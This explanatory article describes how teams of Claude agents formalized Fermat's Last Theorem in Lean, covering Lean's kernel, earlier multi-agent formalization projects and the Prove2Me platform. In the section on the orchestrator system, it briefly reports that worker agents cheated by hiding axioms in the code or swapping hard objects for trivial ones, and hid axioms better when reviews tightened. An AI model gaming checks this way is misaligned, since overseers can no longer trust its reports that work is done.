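# How a team of Claude agents was coordinated to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem

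## What it takes to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637 and left no proof. Andrew Wiles published the first one in 1995, after repairing a gap in it with his former student Richard Taylor. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of instances of Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a version of that proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic published the result on 4 September. It was the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

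In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post from the day of the announcement, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard wrote that he had already been 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and that the formal version follows the early literature and adds nothing to it. But the theorem was the last one left to formalize on a list of 100 that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had kept for twenty years, because formalizing it took a huge amount of work that was hard to divide.

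By 1993, mathematicians had used computers to confirm the theorem for every exponent below 4,000,000, according to lecture notes from MIT. Such a search always leaves infinitely many exponents unchecked. Formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a language like Lean, lets a computer check the general argument that covers all exponents.

### How Lean checks a proof

The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. The smallest example in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* is that one plus one makes two, and it fits on three short lines:

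```
theorem one_plus_one :
    1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line contains the name, the second the statement, and the third the proof. `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", is an instruction to work out both sides and check that they are the same. Lean expands this instruction into a full proof in a very small core language and passes that proof to the kernel, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects each proof.

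Only the kernel has to be correct. A wrong proof will fail even if the person or program that wrote it was careless or found it by blind search. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own versions and check the same proofs. Slides from Lean (2026) list several of these, including nanoda, which is written in the programming language Rust. If two versions give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug.

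A file still compiles, with a warning, if the word `sorry` replaces a proof such as `rfl`, even when the statement is false, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The placeholder is useful because it lets people write down a statement and use it in other proofs before proving it. In a project with many contributors, it is the natural way to mark what remains to be done, but a finished proof must not contain any.

`sorry` relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Axioms are dangerous because a single false one can be used to prove false theorems, such as 2 = 5 in Lean's manual page *Axioms*. Lean therefore tracks which axioms each theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects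 as the same object, and the third picks an element out of any nonempty collection. Any other axiom in the list means that the proof assumes something extra or has a gap. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof of August 2026 uses the three standard axioms and no `sorry`.

The kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine-written statement may lack a hypothesis or be empty of content and still get a proof. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem would be false without the word "positive", since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Adding a condition that no numbers meet would make it trivial to prove and worthless. This is a small worry for the final theorem, because its statement takes one line and uses only school arithmetic. The thousands of intermediate statements are much harder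 to read, but mistakes in them delay the project without making the final theorem unsound. If an intermediate statement is false, nobody will be able to prove it, and if it is too weak, it will not help prove the next one.

A formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem can build on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, rather than start from the axioms. According to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), the library held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors in August 2026. It covers most of an undergraduate degree in mathematics and parts of several master's courses. The formalization has to supply the rest of the mathematics that the proof needs.

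### Why 129 pages are not enough

Wiles's proof was published in 1995 as a 109-page paper of his own and a 20-page paper with Taylor. A formal version is orders of magnitude longer, only partly because it has to include the steps that a trained reader fills in without noticing.

Most of the proof is not in the two papers themselves but in decades of earlier results that they cite. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, an April talk, Buzzard (2026) put the full argument at about 2,000 to 3,000 pages. One theorem it uses, which Barry Mazur proved in 1977, takes up a 150-page paper. A journal referee can accept a citation of Mazur's theorem, but a formalization must include its proof for the kernel to check.

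Definitions are the other burden, and Buzzard thought they were the worse one. Before anyone can prove a theorem about an object in Lean, someone has to define the object in a way that later proofs can use. Defining the natural numbers takes a couple of lines, but defining Riemannian manifolds, a standard notion of curved space, took the Mathlib community many months of thought and review, and relied on many other definitions that needed the same care. Mathlib has elliptic curves and modular forms, the two kinds of object central to Wiles's proof, but it lacked most of the machinery that connects them. The Claude agents had to build modular curves, their Jacobians and much else before they could prove the famous theorems. Their finished proof was about 13 million lines long, over five times the length of Mathlib.

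### The route, in parts

The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. The argument is a proof by contradiction, which derives something impossible from the assumption that a counterexample exists. Three terms are enough to follow the outline. An elliptic curve is a curve with an equation of the form y² = a cubic in x. A modular form is a function with unusually many symmetries, and an elliptic curve is modular if it matches such a form in a precise sense. The mod p representation of a curve, for a prime number p, describes how certain symmetries of the number system shuffle a finite set of points on the curve.

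The proof only needs to cover prime exponents of at least 5, because Mathlib already has the cases 3 and 4, and all other exponents reduce to one of these cases.

1. A counterexample aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would yield an elliptic curve with very strange properties, the Frey curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. Mazur's theorem makes the mod p representation of the Frey curve irreducible, which means that it has no smaller representation inside it.
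3. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem links the curve's mod 3 representation to a modular form, if that representation is irreducible.
4. The 3–5 switch deals with the cases in which the prime 3 does not serve, by moving to the prime 5.
5. Modularity lifting extends the link from the representation to the curve itself, so the Frey curve is modular.
6. Ribet's level lowering then turns the mod p representation into one that comes from a cusp form (a kind of modular form) of weight 2 and level 2, and no such form exists.

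The course page *Math 252* treats modularity lifting as the central part of Wiles's own contribution. Other people first proved the other large theorems, and the agents had to prove those too, though only in the special cases that the argument needs. By Buzzard's reading, the part of the formal proof that rests on Mazur's work covers primes from 17 upwards. For smaller primes, the agents used an earlier Lean proof for regular primes, which is enough because the smallest prime that is not regular is 37.

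The work can be divided because each part of this chain relies only on the statements of other parts, rather than their proofs. A team can work on Mazur's theorem without knowing how modularity lifting is proved. It can also write the last step first, using `sorry` in place of the proofs of earlier results. Each large part can be divided in the same way into smaller ones, down to lemmas that one mathematician or one program can prove in a sitting.

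The parts on this list overlap. Mazur's theorem and Ribet's level lowering, for example, both need modular curves and their Jacobians. If two teams define these objects separately, each may finish a correct proof and then find that the two proofs do not fit together. Somebody has to settle the shared definitions early, and everybody else has to find and use them.

### The project at Imperial College London

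Buzzard was already leading a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem in Lean, with a £1 million grant from the EPSRC, a British public research funder. The grant runs from October 2024 to September 2029. In his 2023 proposal, he promised to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s, rather than formalize the whole proof. Formalizing 2,000 pages of technical mathematics looked like far too much for five years, since earlier formalizations had covered a few hundred pages at most. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the project's public plan, lets contributors assume nontrivial theorems, including Mazur's, "as long as they were published by 31 December 1989".

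The route also differs. Taylor planned it in discussions with Buzzard, and it uses refinements of the Taylor–Wiles method that mathematicians found in the following decades. It starts the same way. Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* constructs the Frey curve and derives a contradiction from two theorems, Mazur's theorem that a Galois representation attached to the curve is irreducible and another that the same representation is reducible. However, the project doesn't use the Langlands–Tunnell theorem or Ribet's theorem, and it works toward a more general modularity lifting theorem than the one Wiles needed.

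Buzzard and several co-workers spent most of 2025 defining a certain space of automorphic forms (a wider family that includes modular forms) and proving that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known that result since the 1960s, so under his own rules he could have assumed it. He did it anyway because speed mattered less to him than getting some of the central objects in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Mathlib, where others could build on them.

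In April 2026 he was still confident of reaching the 1980s by 2029, but said he could not really see a path to formalizing everything by then. He had reasons to doubt that AI would change this. When he asked a model to define Hilbert modular forms in Lean, its first attempt was wrong, its second less wrong and its third nearly right. By then, he thought, it would have been easier to do it himself. He challenged the builders of such systems to formalize Mazur's theorem. Four months later, on the fifth day of their run, the Claude agents proved the case of the theorem that Fermat's Last Theorem requires.

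The opening reduction in the agents' proof follows the Imperial project's blueprint, and 106 files of the finished proof are adapted from that project and from the work on regular primes. Buzzard's project continues after the announcement. He still intends to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document, because its agents formalized a different proof.

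### Agents and their working memory

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Output tokens are the ones the model writes, including its reasoning, and their number is the usual measure of how much work it has done. An agent is one running instance of a model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result goes into the model's input before it writes the next command. In Lean work, the commands search Mathlib, edit files and run the compiler, whose error messages show where a proof fails. The harness is the software that provides the tools and instructions, keeps the loop going and carries messages between agents if there are several. For the August run, Anthropic used a harness based on Claude Code, its coding agent.

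*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from the software verification company Galois, reported that Claude Code could, surprisingly, complete many complex proof steps alone, but still needed a person as project manager.

The agents need a manager largely because their memory is limited. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the task, the files the agent has opened, the error messages, its own earlier reasoning and anything else it needs to consider. When the window fills up, the harness has to cut old text or replace it with a summary, and details are lost. Suppose an agent proves a lemma that holds only for odd primes. Two days later, its notes may list the lemma as done but omit the restriction, so the agent builds on a more general result than it proved. The kernel will reject the faulty proof, but only after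 the agent has wasted effort on it.

An agent can write notes to files and read them again, but on a project this large the notes outgrow its context window, and the agent has to know which ones to look for. More agents can do more work at once, but each sees a different part of the project. Two agents may unknowingly prove the same lemma, or another may spend a day on a statement that the proof no longer needs. Lean doesn't prevent this waste, because its kernel accepts any correct proof, whether or not anyone has a use for it. This happened in Anthropic's first attempts at the theorem, where the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

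## Earlier agent teams and the failed first attempts, to July 2026

The first large agent teams shared code in almost the same way that human programmers already did. A software team usually keeps its code in a shared repository under git, a program that records every change and who made it. Each member works on a private copy and then merges the changes into the main version. If two people have edited the same lines, git reports a conflict and one of them has to resolve it.

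### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had set 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates program code into instructions for a processor, and this one had to be able to compile the Linux operating system.

Coordination was minimal. No agent acted as manager, and the agents could not send each other messages. Each agent ran in an endless loop, with a new session that had no memory of the last one starting after each task. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, git rejected its file and it had to choose another task. After doing the work, an agent fetched the others' changes, resolved any conflicts, merged its own changes and deleted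 the text file. Agents picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem and left notes in progress files for later sessions.

After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three processor families. It still had to call GCC, an established free compiler, for one small part of the startup code on ordinary PCs.

The method worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents had to compile Linux, which was a single test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini split up the task by having GCC compile a random majority of the Linux files and the new compiler the rest. If the result failed to run, the bug had to be in the agent's own share of the files, so different agents could work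 on different bugs.

Carlini never fully solved two other problems. Agents kept reimplementing existing functions, so he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Near the end, new features often broke old ones. He added automatic tests to block such changes, but still could not improve the compiler much.

### A textbook in a week

Formalization looks well suited to this kind of teamwork, since every `sorry` is a separate task and the kernel checks each answer. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, tried it on a much larger scale at FAIR, a Meta research laboratory. They selected 340 definitions and theorems to formalize from a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics with more than 500 pages.

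Their first design was simple. One agent wrote out all the definitions and statements, launched a prover for each theorem and collected the proofs in a file. This was enough for a short paper but not for anything longer than a book chapter, because the agent in charge could not keep track of more. They then moved to a shared repository, where the work went through these steps:

1. A sketcher agent read a chapter and wrote its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.
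2. A prover agent took one theorem and tried to fill in the proof on its own copy of the repository.
3. The prover submitted its change for review. One reviewer agent compared the Lean statements with the book, and another judged the quality of the code.
4. An approved change joined the merge queue. When its turn came, the system added it to the main version and compiled the result. If this failed, the change went back to the prover.
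5. An agent that got stuck described the obstacle in a text file in a shared folder of issues. Maintainer agents worked through these files and could edit any part of the project.

Over one week, about 30,000 Claude 4.5 Opus agents, most of them short-lived, wrote 130,000 lines of Lean and proved all 340 targets. The cost is usually given as $100,000, an estimate that assumes the provider charged much less for text the model had already processed. Without that discount, the cost would have been $430,000.

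The queue in step 4 guaranteed that the main version always compiled, but it became the bottleneck because it handled one change at a time. Changes waited so long that the main version was often different by the time their turn came, and a proof that had been fine when submitted no longer fitted. The agent then had to update it and queue again. After several rounds, some agents gave up and filed an issue. Each new issue brought in another maintainer agent, whose changes joined the same queue.

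About 3,500 agents got a change merged. Some 13,600 others were reviewers, which had no changes of their own to merge. About 6,100 agents ended in failed merges or were lost when people restarted the system. These agents used half of all the input tokens, while the agents with merged changes used a fifth. Gloeckle and colleagues attribute most of this waste to early technical problems, including an overloaded file system and the crowded queue.

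Another 4,700 agents stopped because they needed a result that did not exist yet. They often noted which one, but the system did not use these notes and launched the agents again later. Gloeckle and colleagues concluded that the system should use a dependency graph to schedule when each agent starts.

Duplicate definitions caused trouble that faster machines would not have fixed. Agents working on different chapters defined the same kind of partition (a way to write a whole number as a sum) three times, and an attempt to unify the definitions briefly produced a fourth. Two of the files eventually switched to the shared version. The third had 8,000 lines built on its own definition, so the agents kept that definition and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

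The Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging numbers in a table, caused worse problems. The textbook takes five pages to define it. Two agents defined it separately, and both got it wrong in different ways. Other agents then proved the lemmas that were true under these wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they wrote down counterexamples and filed issues, but none of them looked for the cause. People interrupted the run several times and started new agents to report in depth on what was blocking each remaining theorem.

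Tighter rules did not solve this. When the prompts required agents to document every obstacle, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats" and explained at length why a distant issue kept them from working. With looser rules, the agents took more initiative but also produced more duplicates.

### Why filling gaps in shared files scales badly

Chen and colleagues, who designed the formalization platform Prove2Me, blame much of the congestion on how Lean compiles a project. A Lean file can import other files and use their theorems. When a file changes, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, directly or indirectly. They say it does so even if the change affects only a proof and no statement. A merge queue that tests each change has to wait for all this recompiling to finish.

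Suppose, for example, that 120 files depend on one file of basic lemmas about modular curves, and that each file takes 30 seconds to compile. If an agent replaces one `sorry` in the basic file with a proof, Lean compiles all 121 files, although nothing the other 120 use has changed. This takes about an hour of processor time, or at least six minutes on ten processors. If all changes are of this kind, the queue can accept at most ten an hour.

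If 30 agents work on such files and each finishes one proof an hour, 30 changes arrive every hour and ten get through, so the queue grows by 20 an hour. After eight hours it holds 160 changes, and a new one will wait 16 hours while those ahead of it alter the main version. If each of the 160 has a 1% chance of conflicting with the new change, the chance that it avoids them all is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. The other 80% of changes go back to their agents and then to the end of the queue.

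Doubling the team to 60 agents would not get any more proofs into the main version, and the queue would grow by 50 changes an hour instead of 20. Every merge also creates work outside the queue, because each agent has to recompile its own copy after fetching the latest version.

Real projects are less extreme, because many changes affect files that little else depends on. But the most valuable files are the ones everything uses, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has many of them. Prove2Me avoids the problem by keeping statements and proofs in separate files, so a new proof doesn't affect anything that relies on the statement.

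### A planner and a graph of tasks

Two months after the textbook run, several of the same researchers published a system with a better queue and a dependency graph, which the earlier system had lacked. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on 26 textbooks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6.

In this system, a long-running agent called the orchestrator reads the book and draws up a graph of tasks and their dependencies. If theorem B uses definition A, no worker receives the task for B until the task for A is done. The new merge queue combines several waiting changes and compiles them together. If the build fails, the queue keeps halving the batch until it finds the faulty change. With batches of eight, the queue in the example above could accept up to 80 changes an hour, which is plenty for 30 agents. The gain shrinks if many changes are faulty.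 With one bad change in ten, only 43% of such batches would compile at the first attempt.

The agents wrote about 484,000 lines and formalized 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71.3%. The share ranged from 99% for a course on real analysis to 40% for one on representations of Lie groups. Rammal and colleagues stopped work on each book when further successes became too expensive. The remaining targets often needed mathematics that was neither in Mathlib nor worked out in the book, and most of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also depends on mathematics of this kind.

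The orchestrator was the new weak point. Its context filled up over dozens of planning rounds, and it began to write vague instructions or silently stopped assigning work on difficult theorems. The researchers called this fatigue. They moved part of its work to agents with fresh contexts, including one that studied each failed task and wrote advice for the next attempt, and a supervisor that graded the theorems after each merge.

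To measure how much each of these roles contributed, they removed one role at a time and tested the system on a short book with 39 targets. With the same budget, the full system completed 77% of the targets, compared with 64% without the orchestrator's continued planning, 57% without the analysis of failures and 51% without the supervisor. The sample is small, so the gap between 77% and 64% is only five theorems. The system without continued planning was the most efficient at first, but it fell behind later, when the remaining theorems were hard and the original plan no longer fitted.

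It also helped to have a few agents try to prove the same theorem at once, with the system keeping the first acceptable result. After four hours, teams with three or five agents per task had finished 62% to 68% of the targets, compared with 44% for one agent per task. Early in the run, they also achieved more for the same number of tokens, perhaps because proving easy theorems quickly allowed work to start on the theorems that depended on them.

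Some workers cheated by hiding axioms deep in the code or by replacing a difficult object, such as a manifold, with a much simpler one. Such a replacement could spoil every theorem that used it. Stricter reviews reduced the cheating, but the workers then hid their axioms more carefully.

### When a larger team helps

The compiler and the textbooks show what large teams can do, but not whether a single agent would have done better with the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct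 discussion between agents. The single agents and the teams all had the same tools, prompts and total budget.

On average, the teams did no better than single agents, but the results ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis to a 70% decline on planning. In the financial task, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. The planning task was to craft objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team gave the recipe research and the inventory check to separate agents, which neither job needed, and used up its budget on messages.

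Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was little left to gain and the messages still used tokens. This threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains well under half of the variation in the results.

A coordinator limited the damage from mistakes. One measure compares the extra work that errors cause as they spread, with a single agent set at 1. Agents working separately scored 17.2, and teams with a coordinator scored 4.4. The effect on final results was far smaller, with error rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

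These experiments are a poor guide to how large a team should be for a project like Fermat's Last Theorem. Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents, with models from 2025 and earlier, and allowed an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The August run used about six billion output tokens. With a small fixed budget, every message leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. But the Fermat project was too large for any single agent's context window, and the aim was to finish sooner by using more tokens. A later experiment on web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but that number also depends on the task.

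The lesson about task structure applies better. The large parts of the Fermat proof resemble the financial task, while settling the shared definitions is more like the planning task, where an early mistake ruins later work. A team therefore always needs to know which statements it can rely on and which are still open.

### The first attempts at Fermat

Claude's first attempts at the theorem failed on this point. The agents made early progress but soon fell into the confusion that Anthropic describes. Chen and colleagues add that the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Nobody has published a log of these attempts, so we can't tell whether the agents also had a crowded merge queue or wrong definitions like those in the combinatorics textbook.

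About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts. (Boilerplate is text that recurs from file to file, such as lists of imports.) Anthropic does not give the number of non-boilerplate lines, but the proof has 13 million lines in total, so the 7% must be fewer than about 910,000 lines. That could still be several times the size of the whole combinatorics formalization.

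Later agents could use this material because a correct Lean proof stays correct even when the project around it fails. Their use of it suggests that the early agents could prove useful theorems. However, the early agents lacked a reliable way to see which theorems the project already had and which it still needed.

Anthropic's announcement describes the model behind the successful run as an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, but does not identify the model behind the failed attempts. It therefore does not support the conclusion in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that better coordination alone turned failure into success. The article states that "the same models" finished the job once they had Prove2Me. The announcement also does not give the number or dates of the failed attempts, or how many agents and tokens they used.

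The harness may have changed too. Anthropic reports that the successful run combined Prove2Me with a multi-agent harness based on Claude Code, but does not say which harness the failed attempts used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with the smaller projects that people completed on Prove2Me in June and July 2026. Those projects needed far fewer agents than the combinatorics textbook, but they also used newer models. Separating the platform's effect from that of the models would take an experiment with the same model, with and without Prove2Me. Anthropic has published no such experiment for Fermat's Last Theorem, although 1,000 agents proved it again without Prove2Me in November.

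## How Prove2Me divides a theorem into separate tasks

Prove2Me is a website where AI agents and people prove theorems together in Lean. It records which statements a project contains, which have proofs, and which other statements each proof relies on. The early Fermat agents had no such record. Shuze Chen and Tianyi Peng of Columbia University's business school built the site with Henry Yuen of Columbia's computer science department, Kunal Marwaha of the University of Chicago and Xiaoyang Lu of Purdue University. Peng is also a researcher at Anthropic, where he started the work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

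Chen and four colleagues posted their paper on 25 August 2026, eight days after the Fermat run ended, but it still cites Buzzard's five-year project as an example of how slow formalization is. They describe the platform as open source. They note that earlier swarms of agents ran on a single organization's computers, and they wanted anyone with an agent to be able to contribute. The agent only needs to be able to run shell commands. Its owner gives it one instruction, to read a start page and follow the steps there, and doesn't need to know Lean.

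DAPLab, the Columbia lab that Chen and Peng belong to, describes the central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. "Graph" is more accurate than "tree", because several theorems can use the same lemma.

### One card, one statement

Prove2Me divides work into cards, each of which holds one theorem. To create a card, an agent submits a name, a statement in Lean and a detailed description in ordinary language. The card is then open, and any agent can try to prove the theorem. Contributors can also add tags to a card and vote it up or down.

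Suppose an agent needs to know that the square of an odd number is odd. It could post this statement, with `sorry` where the proof would go:

```
theorem odd_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) :
    Odd (n ^ 2) := by
  sorry
```

When another agent finds a proof, it submits the proof as a separate file, and the platform records the link between the proof and the theorem. Each agent's working copy has the same layout as the server, with separate folders for definitions, theorems and solutions.

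A file that uses `odd_sq` needs only the statement, so Lean doesn't have to recompile that file for a new proof. In the earlier example with 121 files, Lean would compile only the new proof each time, so 30 proofs would take 15 minutes of processor time instead of 30 hours. The proofs also wouldn't have to wait in a merge queue, because no two agents edit the same file.

The server has to check that a submitted proof proves the statement on its card. Lean makes this easy because it treats every statement as a type and every proof as a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "whole number". Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. The server accepts a proof only if it has exactly the type of the statement on the card, so an agent can't finish a difficult card by proving something slightly easier. For example, the server would reject a correct proof that `odd_sq` holds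 for numbers greater than 1, because that proof has a different type.

Agents can run this check themselves before submitting. The setup installs the same versions of Lean and Mathlib that the server uses, because a proof written for one version of Mathlib may fail in another.

Some cards stay open because their statements are false. An agent can disprove such a statement by proving its negation, and a single counterexample is enough if the statement is about all numbers or all graphs. The disproof then appears on the platform, so other agents know not to spend more time on the card. Agents in the combinatorics project also found counterexamples, but they filed them as text notes that nobody followed up.

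### Proofs that rely on open statements

Most interesting theorems are too large for one agent to prove in one piece. Prove2Me therefore lets a proof import statements that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call a proof that imports other cards a proof-sketch. The name may suggest something rough, but a proof-sketch is a complete Lean proof with no `sorry` of its own. This one relies on the card above:

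```
theorem odd_sq_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) :
    Odd ((n ^ 2) ^ 2) := by
  exact odd_sq (n ^ 2) (odd_sq n h)
```

The proof-sketch of `odd_sq_sq` applies `odd_sq` twice, once to n and once to n². Lean can check this step whether or not `odd_sq` has a proof. The result is conditional on `odd_sq`, so the proof-sketch works like a function that takes a proof of `odd_sq` and returns a proof of `odd_sq_sq`.

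Every statement that a proof-sketch imports is a separate card, called a child of the theorem above it. An agent can prove a child without downloading or compiling the parent. If the child is still too hard, an agent can divide it with another proof-sketch. The graph grows downward from the root, which is the final theorem, to the leaves, which are the open statements where agents start when looking for work.

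Lean can confirm that the children are enough to prove the parent, but not that they are true or any easier to prove. For example, an agent could post a copy of the theorem under a new name and prove the original from the copy, which would be a correct proof-sketch but would not advance the project. Dividing a theorem well still takes mathematical judgement, and agents may work on the children for days before discovering that the division was bad.

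Agents can put off proofs in this way, but not definitions, because they can't state a theorem about modular curves until someone has defined modular curves. Much of the work on definitions has to come before the agents can work in parallel.

### Why a closed theorem has a proof

When the last open child of a theorem is proved, the platform closes the parent automatically. This may close the parent's own parent, and so on up to the root. The rule behind this, which Chen and colleagues call Property 1, is that a theorem with an accepted proof-sketch is verified if all the lemmas the sketch imports are verified.

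A short induction extends this from one step to the whole graph:

1. Some closed cards have proofs that import no other cards. The kernel has checked these proofs in full.
2. Take any other closed card, and suppose that each of its children has a complete proof. The proof-sketch turns those proofs into a complete proof of the parent.
3. Starting from the cards in step 1 and moving upward, this covers every closed card, including the root.

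The induction works only if the graph has no cycles. If the proof of A relied on B and the proof of B relied on A, the two proofs would show only that each statement is true if the other is, without proving either.

It also fails if people or agents can edit a statement that others already use. Suppose a proof-sketch relies on a lemma about all primes, and someone later restricts the lemma to odd primes because that version is easier to prove. Once the lemma was proved, its parent would also count as proved, although the parent's proof still needs the lemma for the prime 2. Prove2Me prevents this by making every statement and proof-sketch permanent once submitted, so an agent that finds a mistake has to post a new statement.

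Statements are permanent, so false and superseded ones remain on the platform as clutter. But agents can build on a statement without the risk that it will change, which was not possible in the combinatorics project.

A card is marked closed based on the platform's records. Lean checks each proof-sketch against statements that may end in `sorry` instead of a proof, so the whole tree must also be checked together once the project is finished.

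### Huang's theorem as an example

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a theorem about hypercubes, which generalize the square and the cube to any number of dimensions. Hao Huang published the theorem in a seven-page paper in 2019, and it settled the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

An n-dimensional hypercube has 2ⁿ corners. Each has a label of n zeros and ones, and an edge joins two corners if their labels differ in exactly one place. Huang proved that if you select any set of one more than half of the corners, at least one selected corner has √n or more selected neighbours. In symbols, Δ(H) ≥ √n, where H is the graph of the selected corners and the edges between them, and Δ(H) is the largest number of neighbours that any corner has in H.

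The one extra corner matters because, in an ordinary cube, the four corners whose labels contain an even number of ones have no edges between them, but any fifth corner has three of them as neighbours.

Huang's proof uses a matrix Aₙ with one row and one column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if an edge joins the two corners, and 0 otherwise. The matrices follow a simple rule, in which I is the identity matrix and a semicolon starts a new row:

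A₁ = [0, 1; 1, 0] and Aₙ = [Aₙ₋₁, I; I, −Aₙ₋₁]

The proof also needs eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix A if some nonzero vector v satisfies Av = λv. The proof-sketch for the theorem imports four lemmas and a file that defines the hypercube.

| Card | Statement |
|---|---|
| `huang_matrix_spectrum_sorted` | Half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n, and the other half are −√n. |
| `cauchy_interlacing_sorted` | Let a symmetric N × N matrix have eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N. Delete some rows and the matching columns to leave an m × m matrix with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ … ≥ μₘ. Then λᵢ ≥ μᵢ ≥ λᵢ₊N₋ₘ for each i up to m. |
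| `max_degree_ge_lambda_max` | If a matrix has entries 1 or −1 only where a graph has edges, and 0 elsewhere, its largest eigenvalue is at most the graph's Δ. |
| `huangMatrix_entry_abs` | Without its minus signs, Aₙ records exactly which corners of the hypercube are neighbours. |

The proof-sketch combines them by first deleting from Aₙ the rows and columns of all corners outside H, which leaves a matrix with 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 rows. By Cauchy's theorem, the largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix is at least as large as eigenvalue number 1 + 2ⁿ − (2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1) = 2ⁿ⁻¹ of Aₙ. The first 2ⁿ⁻¹ eigenvalues of Aₙ all equal √n, so the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least √n. Δ(H) is at least as large as that eigenvalue, so it is also at least √n. If H contained exactly half of the corners, Cauchy's theorem would give the next eigenvalue of Aₙ, −√n, and the argument would give no useful bound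 on Δ(H).

The children are mostly independent of each other. Cauchy's theorem holds for every symmetric matrix, so an agent can prove it without using anything about hypercubes. For the eigenvalues of Aₙ, an agent can show that Aₙ² is n times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is √n or −√n. The diagonal entries of Aₙ add up to zero, so the two values must occur equally often. The bound on Δ takes a few lines of work with absolute values. Different agents could prove the children at the same time or in any order, and the main theorem would close after the last proof was finished.

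### A false lemma and its repair

One of the lemmas in this project turned out to be false. The original conjecture is about Boolean functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return 0 or 1. The sensitivity of such a function is the largest number of digits in any one input that would each change the result if changed alone. The conjecture was that a function with low sensitivity must also be simple by other measures, such as the degree of the polynomial that represents it. Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial showed in 1992 that a result about hypercubes like Huang's would be enough to prove it.

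An agent posted a version of the Gotsman–Linial reduction as a card named `gotsman_linial` and imported it in a proof-sketch. A second agent disproved the statement, which lacked a condition for a boundary case. The first agent added the condition in a new card, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, and the corrected theorem closed the whole branch.

The new name suggests that the problem was at zero, and the reduction shows how it could arise there. Roughly, the reduction starts from a function h with the following property. Whenever the selected corners of an n-dimensional cube are not exactly half of all its corners, some corner has at least h(n) neighbours on its own side, selected or unselected. It follows that every Boolean function of degree d has sensitivity at least h(d).

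If h is 1 everywhere, the assumption is true in every dimension from 1 up, because one side has more than half of the corners and must contain two neighbours. But the conclusion is false for a function that always returns 0, since its degree and sensitivity are both 0 while h(0) is 1. Requiring h(0) to be 0 removes this counterexample. A human reader would hardly notice the problem, since nobody would apply the reduction to a constant function, but a Lean statement covers every case it doesn't exclude.

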